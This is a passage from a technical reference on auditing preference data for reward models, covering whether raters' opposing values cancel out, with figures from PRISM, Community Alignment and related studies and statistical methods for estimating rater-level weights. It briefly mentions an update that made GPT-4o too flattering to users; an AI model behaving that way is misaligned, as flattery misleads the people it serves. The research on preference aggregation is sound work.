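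The main survey used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for advice on talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four short answers to each. For 70% of the requests, three of the answers varied along one of the two dimensions, with one at each end and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

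The researchers scored each choice as 0 (traditional or survival), 0.5 (balanced) or 1 (secular or self-expression) and averaged each person's scores, excluding choices of the default. In every country the averages had a single peak around the balanced midpoint, with many people on each side of it on both dimensions. The five countries had similar distributions, so nearly all the variation was between people in the same country.

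This resembles the even split required for raters' preferences to cancel out, but indifferent raters would produce a similar pattern. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per person on each dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three scored answers would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three choices. Some of the hump must therefore be due to chance, but the averages don't show how much. They also don't show whether raters split evenly on any single property, because "traditional" covers prayer, patriotism and obeying one's father.

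Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 older language models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

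Raters usually compare answers sampled from models like these. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If those chances were the same for every request, only about 8% of random pairs would contain exactly one traditional answer, and 16% would contain exactly one survival answer. When a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, religious raters may want an answer that mentions the comfort of faith, but their choices can't reveal that preference if both candidates offer secular comfort.

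To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues simulated raters who never disagreed by having a language model always pick the answer closer to one chosen value. They took the questions from PRISM, an earlier dataset, and trained Llama models on these choices. In one case, they chose tradition as the value and trained the smaller Llama model with DPO. Its answers beat the original model's for traditional values 49% of the time when the candidate answers came from one model, and 56% when they came from 21 models. The figure rose to 81% when they prompted a single model to write four answers with diverse values.

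If a reward model trained on ordinary samples gives no weight to religious comfort, the most likely reason is therefore a lack of contrasting pairs, and an auditor shouldn't assume that opposing preferences cancelled out. The Community Alignment dataset supplies such pairs, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, mostly between answers that the researchers had prompted to be diverse. But a developer who collects comparisons this way and then pools them may gain little. If the two sides are balanced, their preferences will cancel out and the weight will stay near zero.

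### Disagreement in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose, and the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values or controversies. Each participant rated up to four answers to their opening question on a scale from 1 to 100.

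Participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving each an average importance of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. So raters may differ both in their values and in whether they think a chatbot should share them.

In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked almost the same question, "Does God exist?", and their preferences still differed. The similar wording makes it less likely that they only appeared to disagree because they asked about different things, which is a risk when people choose their own topics. But fourteen people are too few to show that believers and non-believers form opposed camps, and only one person rated each set of answers.

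Kirk and colleagues also found that no model could satisfy a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice among four models only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. As with the two workout plans, this needn't mean that people want opposite things.

### Parties and countries

The clearest measured disagreement is over political slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) reports an experiment with two fact-checking chatbots, one designed to lean left and the other right. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

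These preferences are opposite but not equally strong. In log-odds, liberals gave the left-leaning bot a weight of about +2.1 and conservatives gave it about −0.6. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the left-leaning bot would win 62% of the time, which is a pooled weight of 0.5. The preferences would cancel out only if about 73% of the pool were conservative. However, people were choosing between whole chatbots, so the weights may not apply to slant in a single answer.

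Partisans seem to agree more when a neutral answer is available. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions. Even many Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw a leftward lean in nearly every model's answer on 18 of the 30 questions.

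The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral, which reduced perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and raised satisfaction (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Hall adds, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, that partisans did not seem to want a chatbot that echoed their own views. A developer who pools both parties' ratings may therefore get a reward model that rewards neutrality and puts a weaker weight on slant in either direction.

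Evidence on national differences is less direct. *PLURAL* (2026) presents about 500,000 artificial preferences between chatbot answers, derived from survey responses in 20 countries. The data preserve the survey's differences between and within countries, and 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on the data better represented their national values. But a person can find an answer typical of her country without wanting it from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues asked about preferences directly and found little difference between countries. They suggest this may be because the requests in their study were everyday and non-political. Opposition between countries is therefore only inferred from surveys about God, abortion and national pride, and it may appear only when users ask about such topics.

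### What raters chose

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) estimated how particular properties of answers relate to raters' choices in several datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each one. They then measured how strongly each difference was associated with the raters' choices, holding length constant.

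| Property of an answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts a definite opinion instead of neutrality or uncertainty | PRISM | −8 |
| Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM | −14 |
| Does not present both sides' arguments | PRISM | 0 |
| Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | Community Alignment | +1 |
| Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | Community Alignment | +17 |
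| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | Community Alignment | −25 |
| Emphasises environmental sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |
| Is optimistic and omits social criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | Community Alignment | −5 |
| Offers general emotional support instead of practical advice | PRISM | +7 |
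| Uses the first person and shares experiences or opinions | PRISM | +2 |
| Avoids mentioning that the writer is an AI | PRISM | +8 |

Each figure is an answer's win rate when it has more of the property than its rival, minus its win rate when it has less. A difference of +17 points means the answer with more of the property wins about 58.5% of the time, which corresponds to a pooled weight of about 0.34. The figures are weaker evidence than minimal pairs would give, because they are correlations from pairs that also differ in other ways and the short descriptions are rough.

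### Giving a verdict or withholding it

On political questions, most raters seem to want a substantive answer that doesn't take sides. PRISM raters gave lower scores to answers that asserted a definite opinion, and even lower scores to refusals to give any opinion.

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries rated criteria for answers to contested questions, from −10 (avoid) to +10 (do). One question was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The average rating was positive for presenting arguments on both sides and negative for taking a clear, one-sided stance.

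Kirk and colleagues mention PRISM participants who wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them, while others wanted neutrality. People who want political verdicts appear to be outnumbered, so a reward model would probably give such verdicts a negative weight. Omitting one side's arguments has a weight of zero in PRISM, which is harder to explain. Raters' opposing preferences may cancel out, raters may not care, or the property may be poorly described.

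It is more plausible that raters want opposite things when a user asks what she herself should do. In Community Alignment, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances, instead of giving a definite recommendation, changed the win rate by only one point. This near-zero weight is the closest available measurement of how raters would treat a verdict on the dementia question. But most of these requests were about matters such as travel or writing, where raters may not care how definite the advice is. For personal moral questions, the opposition is only inferred and nobody knows how evenly raters split, but neither side has an obvious majority, so their preferences are a strong candidate for cancellation.

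In one CoVal question, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to legally avoid hiring them. The positively rated criteria included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. An answer could perhaps do both, but there is a tension between them. The ratings don't show how many people wanted each, because nobody else rated the criteria that participants wrote themselves. Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter set of criteria for each question, which keeps only highly rated ones that are compatible with each other. A developer who trained on the shorter set would not see this conflict.

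OpenAI's Model Spec already has written rules for many of these questions. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the same participants' rankings of answers with the Model Spec, as a language model interpreted it, and found about 80% agreement. Mismatches were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether participants agreed with each other on any of these subjects.

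### Deference to family and authority

A user might ask whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. Some raters will want the chatbot to give great weight to her parents' view, and others will want it to tell her the decision is hers. The best evidence of this opposition is the survey by Zhang and colleagues. People chose answers at both ends of the traditional dimension, and the average was near the middle even when the researchers counted the default answers.

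But the choices in Community Alignment favoured, by 17 points, traditional and cautious answers that respect authority, and the strength of this preference varied by country. Caution may explain much of the effect, since someone can prefer careful advice about money without wanting adults to obey their parents. There is therefore some direct evidence that raters have opposite preferences about tradition in general, and these may be nearly balanced. Opposite preferences about deference to family in particular are an inference, and nobody has isolated that property well enough to estimate the balance.

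### Religious reasons

Raters in Community Alignment marked down cultural or spiritual reflections by 25 points, but the answers they were compared with gave practical details, which most people want. Movva and colleagues found that this preference varied with raters' politics, and their estimates for individual raters imply that only about one in ten preferred the reflections. People who want spiritual content are therefore outvoted on everyday requests. But in PRISM, a neutral discussion of religion raised the win rate by 9 points, presumably because the user had asked about religion.

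Raters are more likely to disagree about religious content when religion is relevant but the user hasn't mentioned it. When CoVal participants considered a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion called for relevant Islamic context, and another called for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Raters face the same problem with a grieving user who says nothing about her beliefs. Researchers have recorded opposing preferences in such cases, but not how many people hold each. The balance surely depends on where the raters live, and a pool could be almost evenly split in a country where about half the people are devout. If the user mentions her church, most raters would probably accept a religious answer, so the reward model can learn to favour one on questions like hers.

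### Frankness, kindness and comfort

Groups of raters can have opposite preferences about frankness. In Community Alignment, raters more often preferred optimistic answers that left out social criticism, whereas Reddit users, whose preferences were taken from votes on comments, favoured a critical stance that emphasised negative consequences. Movva and colleagues warn that such preferences may cancel out when developers mix datasets, as they commonly do. This could happen even if the raters within each group agreed with each other.

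The figures measure this opposition only for a critical tone in general. They don't show how raters divide over telling someone that her novel isn't good enough to publish. A single pool of users may well favor kindness, as happened when OpenAI's update made GPT-4o too flattering.

Encouraging independence can also conflict with offering comfort. Suppose a lonely user returns to a chatbot every evening, and one answer comforts her while another gently suggests that she call a friend. Raters might well disagree about which is better, but none of the measurements above compares the two, so whether they disagree, and how evenly, is unknown. The closest figures are for emotional content in general, which lost 5 points in Community Alignment. Individual raters' estimated weights also varied little there, which suggests that raters were nearly indifferent to it. In PRISM, general emotional support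 gained 7 points.

A user who is comforted may also rate the response highly without seeing its long-term effects. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about people who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. If raters judge one conversation at a time, most could prefer comforting responses to ones that encourage independence, which would leave people who come to rely on the chatbot worse off.

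### An AI's statements about its own feelings

When a user asks a chatbot whether it is sad, it could say yes, deny having feelings or say that nobody knows. Raters may want different answers, because some enjoy a companion that seems to have feelings while others find such claims deceptive. These studies contain only indirect evidence about these preferences. PRISM raters gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though they penalized refusals more. Those phrases often introduce an answer that avoids the question, so raters may have disliked the evasion more than the denial.

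In PRISM, first-person answers that shared experiences or opinions gained just 2 points. A weight this close to zero could result from raters' opposite preferences cancelling out, but many of these answers probably gave opinions about politics or food and didn't claim any feelings. We can therefore only suppose that raters disagree about how an AI should talk about its feelings, and we have no estimate of how they split. An auditor should test claims and denials of feeling separately, since a rater who dislikes one may also dislike the other.

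### Animals, the environment and future people

A reward model is less likely to ignore a property that benefits some of its raters, because those raters can choose answers that have it. This is why the painkiller warning kept a small positive weight as long as the other raters were indifferent. Animals and people not yet born don't rate answers, so however much an answer affects them, their interests count only as far as raters care about them.

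Suppose a user asks how to get rid of mice, and one answer advises against glue traps because the animals die slowly. If 20% of raters care about this and give the advice a weight of +1.5, while the rest find it a little preachy and give it −0.32, the pooled weight is zero. It would still be zero if mice suffered ten times as much, unless that changed how raters felt.

Raters won't necessarily ignore absent parties. If most of them dislike cruelty to animals, the advice will get a positive weight. The disagreement and even split among raters in this example are suppositions, since none of these studies measured preferences about animal welfare in answers. The instructions to raters may matter too. Zhang and colleagues told the Community Alignment raters to rely only on their own preferences and not to consider what others might value. A rater who cares about mice could still choose accordingly,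 but one who only thinks that somebody should speak for them might not.

The evidence is better for the environment, which also affects future people. The 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment varied with raters' country and politics, and individual estimates again suggest that about one rater in ten had the opposite preference. The penalty is far from zero, so the preferences did not cancel, and raters who favored sustainability were outvoted on these requests.

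Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters were hostile to environmental protection, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples they examined, sustainability was irrelevant to the request. In one, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Raters could reasonably reject that answer and still want to hear about emissions when choosing between a train and a plane. A reward model could wrongly extend the penalty to questions where the environment matters, and this may do the most harm to people not yet born.

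PRISM offers the closest evidence of how people outside the rater pool are affected. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of participants, used each group's ratings to select a model, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups from only one part of the population tended to select models that outsiders liked less. Models selected by panels of 100 White Americans seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than those selected by representative panels of the same size, but they suited people who weren't White less well.

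The researchers could detect that loss because they also had ratings from the people the panels excluded. An auditor can make the same check for any group of people they can recruit. Animals and future people cannot give ratings, so the auditor has to decide in advance which of their interests to test for.

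## Auditing preference data when each rater is identified

Some preference datasets record which rater made each choice. This lets an auditor see whether some raters consistently pick answers that give a verdict while others reject them, which pooled choices can't show. Before estimating how much weight raters give a property, the auditor needs to check that some of the paired answers differ in it. The auditor also needs to check that raters would make similar choices a week later, because a split between them means little if their choices aren't stable.

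### Do the pairs differ in the property?

To find out whether raters' preferences about verdicts cancel out, an auditor should first count the pairs where one answer gives a verdict and the other doesn't. A language model can label the answers if people check a sample of its labels.

The number of such pairs per rater matters as much as the total. In Community Alignment, an average rater made about 65 comparisons. Movva and colleagues found that 12% of the dataset involved making the answer depend on the user's circumstances, a property close to withholding a verdict. An average rater would therefore have seen about eight pairs that could show whether she prefers a verdict. If most of those were about travel, they would show little about what she wants said to the daughter of a woman with dementia. The auditor should therefore also count the pairs for each kind of question.

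### Finding properties without a list

An auditor who searches only for verdicts will miss other properties. The method that produced Movva and colleagues' win rates can also find properties nobody thought to look for. It has four steps.

1. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers that summarise its meaning, represents each answer as 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a description of how the two differ.
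2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 new numbers. On average only about four of the 32 can be nonzero for a pair. This restriction pushes each number to stand for one recurring difference, such as paragraphs instead of lists, and its sign shows which answer has more of it.
3. A language model reads five pairs with high values of one number and describes what sets the answers apart. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values.
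4. A logistic regression estimates how much each property changes the log-odds of a choice, holding constant the difference in length.

The first three steps do not use the raters' choices. This is an advantage because a method that selects properties that predict the choices would tend to discard a property on which the raters' opposing preferences cancel out.

On average, about 20 of the 32 properties in a dataset got a description that passed the test. Predicting choices from all the properties together achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one property that was active for that pair, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive properties.

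The method is coarse, though. Allowing 128 numbers instead of 32 on Community Alignment raised the count of distinct, well-described properties from 24 to 72. An auditor using the default could easily miss a property as narrow as advice to mislead a relative. The embeddings also cover only the answers, so verdicts on slavery and on dementia care may look like the same property, and the estimate would average their weights.

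### Datasets with opposite preferences

Movva and colleagues also checked how much the datasets that developers combine agree with each other. They had a language model label 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for the same list of properties, then estimated each property's effect in each dataset.

Preferences about jokes and informality clearly conflicted between datasets. A flippant joke in place of advice raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it, and that dislike was the largest effect in PRISM of any property on the list.

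The datasets also disagree about refusals. In the dataset-specific results, answers lost 31 points on LMArena for refusing the user's request and 14 points on HH-RLHF for complying with a violent or illegal one. These correspond to weights on refusing of about −0.64 and +0.28. If the two kinds of pair were otherwise alike, a mixture with 31% of its refusal comparisons from LMArena and 69% from HH-RLHF would give refusals a weight of zero. But they aren't quite alike, so a reward model may learn to penalize refusals of requests like LMArena's and reward refusals of requests like HH-RLHF's.

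Reward models learn these preferences. One that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena's votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal property was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%.

An auditor of mixed data can treat each dataset as a single rater and estimate a separate weight for it. This requires only a record of which dataset each comparison came from, which a developer should have even if the raters are anonymous. But the raters, questions and candidate answers all differ between datasets, so opposite weights don't prove that the raters would disagree about the same pair of answers.

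### A weight for each rater

Within a dataset, the auditor can fit a model that gives every rater a separate weight:

P(rater a picks the first answer) = σ(α + wₐz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the property the first answer has than the second, ℓ is how much longer the first answer is, γ is the weight of length, and α accounts for any tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. In the model, the raters' weights, wₐ, follow a normal distribution whose mean is the average weight and whose standard deviation is the spread.

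The simpler method of estimating each rater's weight separately and counting the positive and negative estimates can give badly wrong results. A rater who has judged 25 pairs that differ in the property gets an estimate with a standard error of about 0.4. If every rater were indifferent, roughly half of these estimates would be positive and half negative, and the auditor would report two camps that don't exist. The model avoids this by subtracting the variation expected from chance. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.64 and each has a standard error of 0.4, the estimated spread of the raters' true weights is √(0.64² − 0.4²), or 0.5.

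Movva and colleagues fitted the model in two stages, first estimating a weight and a standard error for each rater, then combining them. They used only raters with at least 200 comparisons. The two-stage method can fail with fewer comparisons, because a rater who picked the verdict all eight times has no finite best-fitting weight, and dropping such raters removes those with the firmest opinions. Fitting all raters in a single model solves this by pulling extreme estimates towards the average.

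Properties that tend to occur together need separate terms. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the range of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the total number of citations lowered it by 3.5. These effects could partly offset each other in an audit that measured only whether an answer cites a lot, and the auditor could mistake that for disagreement between raters.

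The mean weight can also differ from the pooled weight. In the earlier example of a mild majority, the mean was −0.52 and the pooled weight was zero. The auditor should therefore also fit one common weight to all the choices, and look into any property where either the mean or the pooled weight is near zero.

### How many raters are on the other side

With a mean and a spread, the auditor can estimate what share of raters has the opposite preference to the average one:

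opposed share = Φ(−|mean| / spread)

Raters in Community Alignment clearly preferred lists to prose on the whole, but nearly one in five preferred prose. Movva and colleagues report a mean preference for prose over lists of −0.37, with a spread of 0.42 across raters. The share of raters who preferred prose is therefore Φ(−0.37/0.42) = Φ(−0.88), or 19%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Their own figure is 18%, and rounding probably explains the difference.

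The study lists the five properties with the largest spreads and the five with the smallest. The opposed shares below come from applying the formula to the study's figures. Some properties are reworded to describe what an answer contains.

| Property of an answer | Mean | Spread | Opposed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
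| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Economic or financial framing | −0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |
| Emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Culturally specific or international framing | −0.05 | 0.08 | 27% |
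| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Food and cooking | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

These weights measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a property, so they are smaller than the weights elsewhere in this reference, which compare an answer that has the property with one that lacks it. Multiplying by two or three converts them, judging by the properties for which Movva and colleagues also report win rates. The conversion doesn't change the opposed share, because it scales the mean and the spread equally.

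The five most divisive properties all have mean weights clearly different from zero. One side of each disagreement was much larger or stronger, so pooling the raters would weaken the preference without changing its direction. The means near zero all belong to the properties with the smallest spreads, which raters barely cared about. The best published table of rater-level weights therefore contains no case of full cancellation and gives little support to the view that cancellation is common.

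The opposed share is also a poor warning sign by itself. It reaches 40% for emotional content, even though raters were nearly indifferent to it, and it is the same for economic framing as for prose. An auditor should flag a property only if its mean is near zero and its spread is large.

#### What the table could be hiding

The table covers only ten of the 31 properties for which Movva and colleagues estimated spreads. Since they ranked the properties by spread, the other 21 must lie between 0.08 and 0.21. One of these may be making the answer depend on the user's circumstances, which changed the win rate by only one point and appears in neither list. If they ranked it, its spread converts to between about 0.2 and 0.6 in ordinary log-odds, which could mean anything from raters hardly caring to raters having moderate preferences that almost exactly cancelled. So the property closest to the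 verdict in the dementia example could still be a real case of cancelling preferences, but we can't tell from the published figures.

The raters were also unusual, because people who complete 200 comparisons are more practised than most and perhaps keener on answers they can scan quickly, which could affect how they judge lists.

The 19% opposed share for prose also assumes that raters' preferences follow a bell curve. If raters instead formed two camps, with 60% at −0.71 and 40% at +0.14, the mean would still be −0.37 and the spread 0.42, but the opposed share would be 40%. By Cantelli's inequality, this mean and spread are compatible with any opposed share from zero to 56%. The assumed shape matters most when the share is small. A medical analysis, *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations*, uses a similar formula only when the share is between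 15% and 85%, and four of the five most divisive properties have shares below 15%.

An auditor can avoid assuming a shape by shrinking each rater's estimate towards the mean and then counting how many remain on the other side. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1*, which describes methods for a survey of well-being in many countries, gives the formula:

adjusted weight = mean + (estimate − mean) × √(spread² / (spread² + standard error²))

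A rater whose estimated weight on prose is +0.10, with a standard error of 0.6, has an adjusted weight of −0.10, so she no longer counts as opposed. Another rater at +0.30, with a standard error of 0.3, moves only to +0.18 and still counts as opposed. A histogram of the adjusted weights may also show whether the distribution has two peaks, but only if most raters have enough comparisons.

#### The same pattern in PRISM

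In a second rater-level study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used different people and a different method. They analysed the scores that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to 29,347 answers, and measured 12 properties of the answers with simple programs that counted words, list items or phrases typical of refusals. After correcting for multiple tests, they found stable differences between raters for five of the 12 properties.

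Length had the largest spread, at 0.17, with a mean of +0.23 on the same scale. The formula implies that 9% of raters prefer shorter answers. Refusals and disclaimers had the second-largest spread, at 0.12. Raters marked them down on average, but a rough conversion of the published figures suggests that nearly a quarter of raters preferred them. Phrases expressing caution had a mean of almost exactly zero, but their spread was not among the five largest. Raters may have been indifferent to these phrases, or the phrases may be a poor measure of caution, since they had almost no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was.

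So the most divisive properties in PRISM also had a clear mean where the published figures allow a check. The two studies suggest that an auditor should expect dilution more often than cancellation, but the properties they examined mostly concern style and everyday topics, so cancellation could still occur over harder moral questions.

### Variation that does not come from raters

Chen and colleagues also let each property's weight vary between conversations by the same rater. For most properties, this variation was at least as large as the variation between raters. For instance, people wanted longer answers to long questions and minded refusals less on controversial topics. An auditor who ignores this may mistake differences between questions for differences between raters. People who habitually write long questions might only seem to like long answers. Chen and colleagues checked for this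 error, and the spread for length stayed at 0.17.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored personal details, called memories, and the other didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions for using memories, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%, and called the rest ties. This near-even split could easily be mistaken for people who like personalisation cancelling out people who find it intrusive.

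The balance shifted with the model that wrote the answers. People preferred the personalised version from GPT-5.2 by 44% to 35% and from Claude Opus 5 by 48% to 37%, but rejected it from Gemini 3.1 Pro by 60% to 31%. Some of the overall balance therefore came from how well each model used the memories. The study doesn't report how much raters differed, so some may also have opposing preferences. To separate the two effects, an auditor would add a term for the model that wrote each answer and check whether raters still differ.

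### How many raters and comparisons

To establish cancellation, the auditor has to show that the mean is close to zero. One way is to choose a narrow band in advance, such as −0.1 to +0.1 in log-odds, and require the mean's whole 95% confidence interval to fall inside it. At the edges of that band, the property would win 47.5% or 52.5% of minimal pairs. A mean that just isn't significantly different from zero is no evidence of cancellation, because a small dataset gives that result for almost any property.

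For weak to moderate preferences, the standard error of the mean is roughly

√((spread² + 4/n) / m)

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of pairs differing in the property that each has judged. Suppose the spread is 1 and the estimated mean is exactly zero. With 20 such pairs each, the auditor needs about 460 raters for the interval to fit inside the band. With 200 pairs each, she still needs about 390, because extra comparisons do nothing to reduce the variation between people. With only five pairs each, she needs about 690 raters but fewer than 3,500 comparisons in all, instead of 78,000. For detecting cancellation, then, it is far cheaper to recruit more people than to ask the same people more questions.

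But the auditor learns little about any particular rater. The PRISM participants held a median of six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights twice, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so few conversations, even if the raters really differ. They could still detect the spread across raters because estimating it uses data from all 1,396 raters at once. That evidence depends on the model's assumptions, however, and a cruder method with fewer assumptions confirmed a spread for only two of the 12 properties.

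Movva and colleagues got steadier results with hundreds of comparisons per rater. They randomly split the raters in half and estimated each property's spread in both halves. The two resulting rankings of the 31 properties had a correlation of 0.77. The researchers also learned individual raters' weights on prose from up to 16 conversations, which slightly improved predictions of those raters' choices in other conversations. The disagreement about lists is therefore a stable feature of these raters.

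### Comparing groups

Once the auditor has found a spread, they next ask which raters are on each side. They usually fit one model in which all raters share a weight and another in which each group has its own, then test whether the second fits significantly better. Movva and colleagues ran this test for country, age, gender, education and politics, and found, for example, that the weight on prose varied with age, gender and education.

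These results show that the groups' weights differ, but not by how much or in which direction. One statistically significant result links raters' politics to their weight on food and cooking, a property tied for the smallest spread of all. With enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. An auditor looking for opposing preferences should report each group's weight with a confidence interval and check whether any two groups' weights have opposite signs.

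#### Choices from the same person

The test may also make differences look more certain than they are. Its equations have no term for individual raters, so it treats a thousand choices by five people as if a thousand people had made them. If the spread within a group is 0.5 and each rater has judged 100 relevant pairs, omitting this term makes the standard error of the group's average weight 2.7 times too small.

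*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested 18 preferences using people's comparisons of stories by different language models. Ten were significant when the analysis allowed only for chance variation between pairs of stories. One of these was an overall preference for GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's, which appeared in at least 99.9% of the resampled datasets. It was no longer significant once the analysis also allowed for variation between raters.

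The auditor can fix this by keeping the rater-specific weights in the model and letting only their mean differ between groups. Where several people judged each pair, the auditor can also test whether the spread in those weights exceeds chance by shuffling the raters' names within each pair. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used this kind of test on people's written explanations of their judgements. It randomly reassigned the names attached to the responses on each item, recalculated the differences between people, and repeated this 5,000 times. The real differences exceeded chance for 15 of 20 features of the explanations in one dataset and 18 of 20 in another. In preference data, the same shuffle would preserve the split on every pair and remove only the link between a rater's choices on different pairs.

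#### Many tests at once

Testing 31 properties in five kinds of group means 155 tests. If no group differed on anything, about eight would still be significant at the 5% level. Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, but they divided by only 31, the number of properties. Dividing by 155 would leave 11 of their 17 significant results. Politics would still be significantly linked to spiritual reflections and sustainability, but not to food, and country would no longer be significantly linked to sustainability.

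Such a strict correction may be a mistake in a first search, because a cancelled property that the auditor misses will probably stay hidden, whereas a false alarm requires only a follow-up test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the shuffling study used, limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results and misses fewer real effects. The auditor can then collect new minimal pairs for the flagged properties and apply the strict threshold to the new data.

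#### Camps that no survey question identifies

Group comparisons can miss a sharp split among raters. Suppose half the raters have a weight of +1 on verdicts and half have −1, and that the +1 half includes 55% of the women and 45% of the men. The average weight is then +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men. An auditor who looked only at gender would see a small difference and conclude that people broadly agree. An audit should therefore measure the spread across all raters before comparing groups, and shouldn't treat a lack of group differences as evidence that raters agree about a property.

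*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) found camps of this kind when it sorted people into three clusters by how they judged whether tweets were sexist. Cluster membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. However, these people were judging tweets for sexism, not choosing between chatbot answers.

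An auditor can also cluster raters by their choices, but should form the clusters from half of each rater's comparisons and test them on the other half. Clustering will produce groups that differ in the choices used to form them, even if every rater was guessing.

Asking raters about the property directly may work better than asking who they are. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on earlier conversations later gave length less weight. The relative importance raters gave to broad qualities such as creativity and safety didn't predict how much weight they gave length, and adding demographic details made predictions of their choices slightly worse. A question such as "Should the chatbot tell you what it would do?" could separate raters who want a verdict from those who don't with less effort than a long demographic survey.

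### Does a rater answer the same way twice?

A rater-specific model treats a rater who guesses as having a weight of zero, so a large spread in the raters' weights is evidence against guessing. But raters usually do all their comparisons within a short time, so the preferences they show may be temporary. The spread may also be too uncertain to rely on if each rater has judged only a few relevant pairs. The auditor can address both problems by showing some raters the same minimal pairs again.

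A rater who picks the verdict with probability q will make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Comparing this with how often two different raters agree separates the possibilities:

| Raters | One rater, asked twice, agrees | Two different raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| Half at +2, half at −2 | 79% | 50% |
| All at +2 | 79% | 79% |

The first two rows both have a pooled weight of zero, and only the repeated choices distinguish them. If preferences are this strong, about 50 repeated choices are enough to tell them apart. If the two camps are at +0.5 and −0.5, a rater repeats her choice only 53% of the time, and distinguishing that from guessing takes about 1,100 repeated choices.

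These percentages apply to minimal pairs. With ordinary pairs, a rater may repeat her choice because one answer is better organised, so her consistency is not evidence of a preference about verdicts.

#### How unstable real answers are

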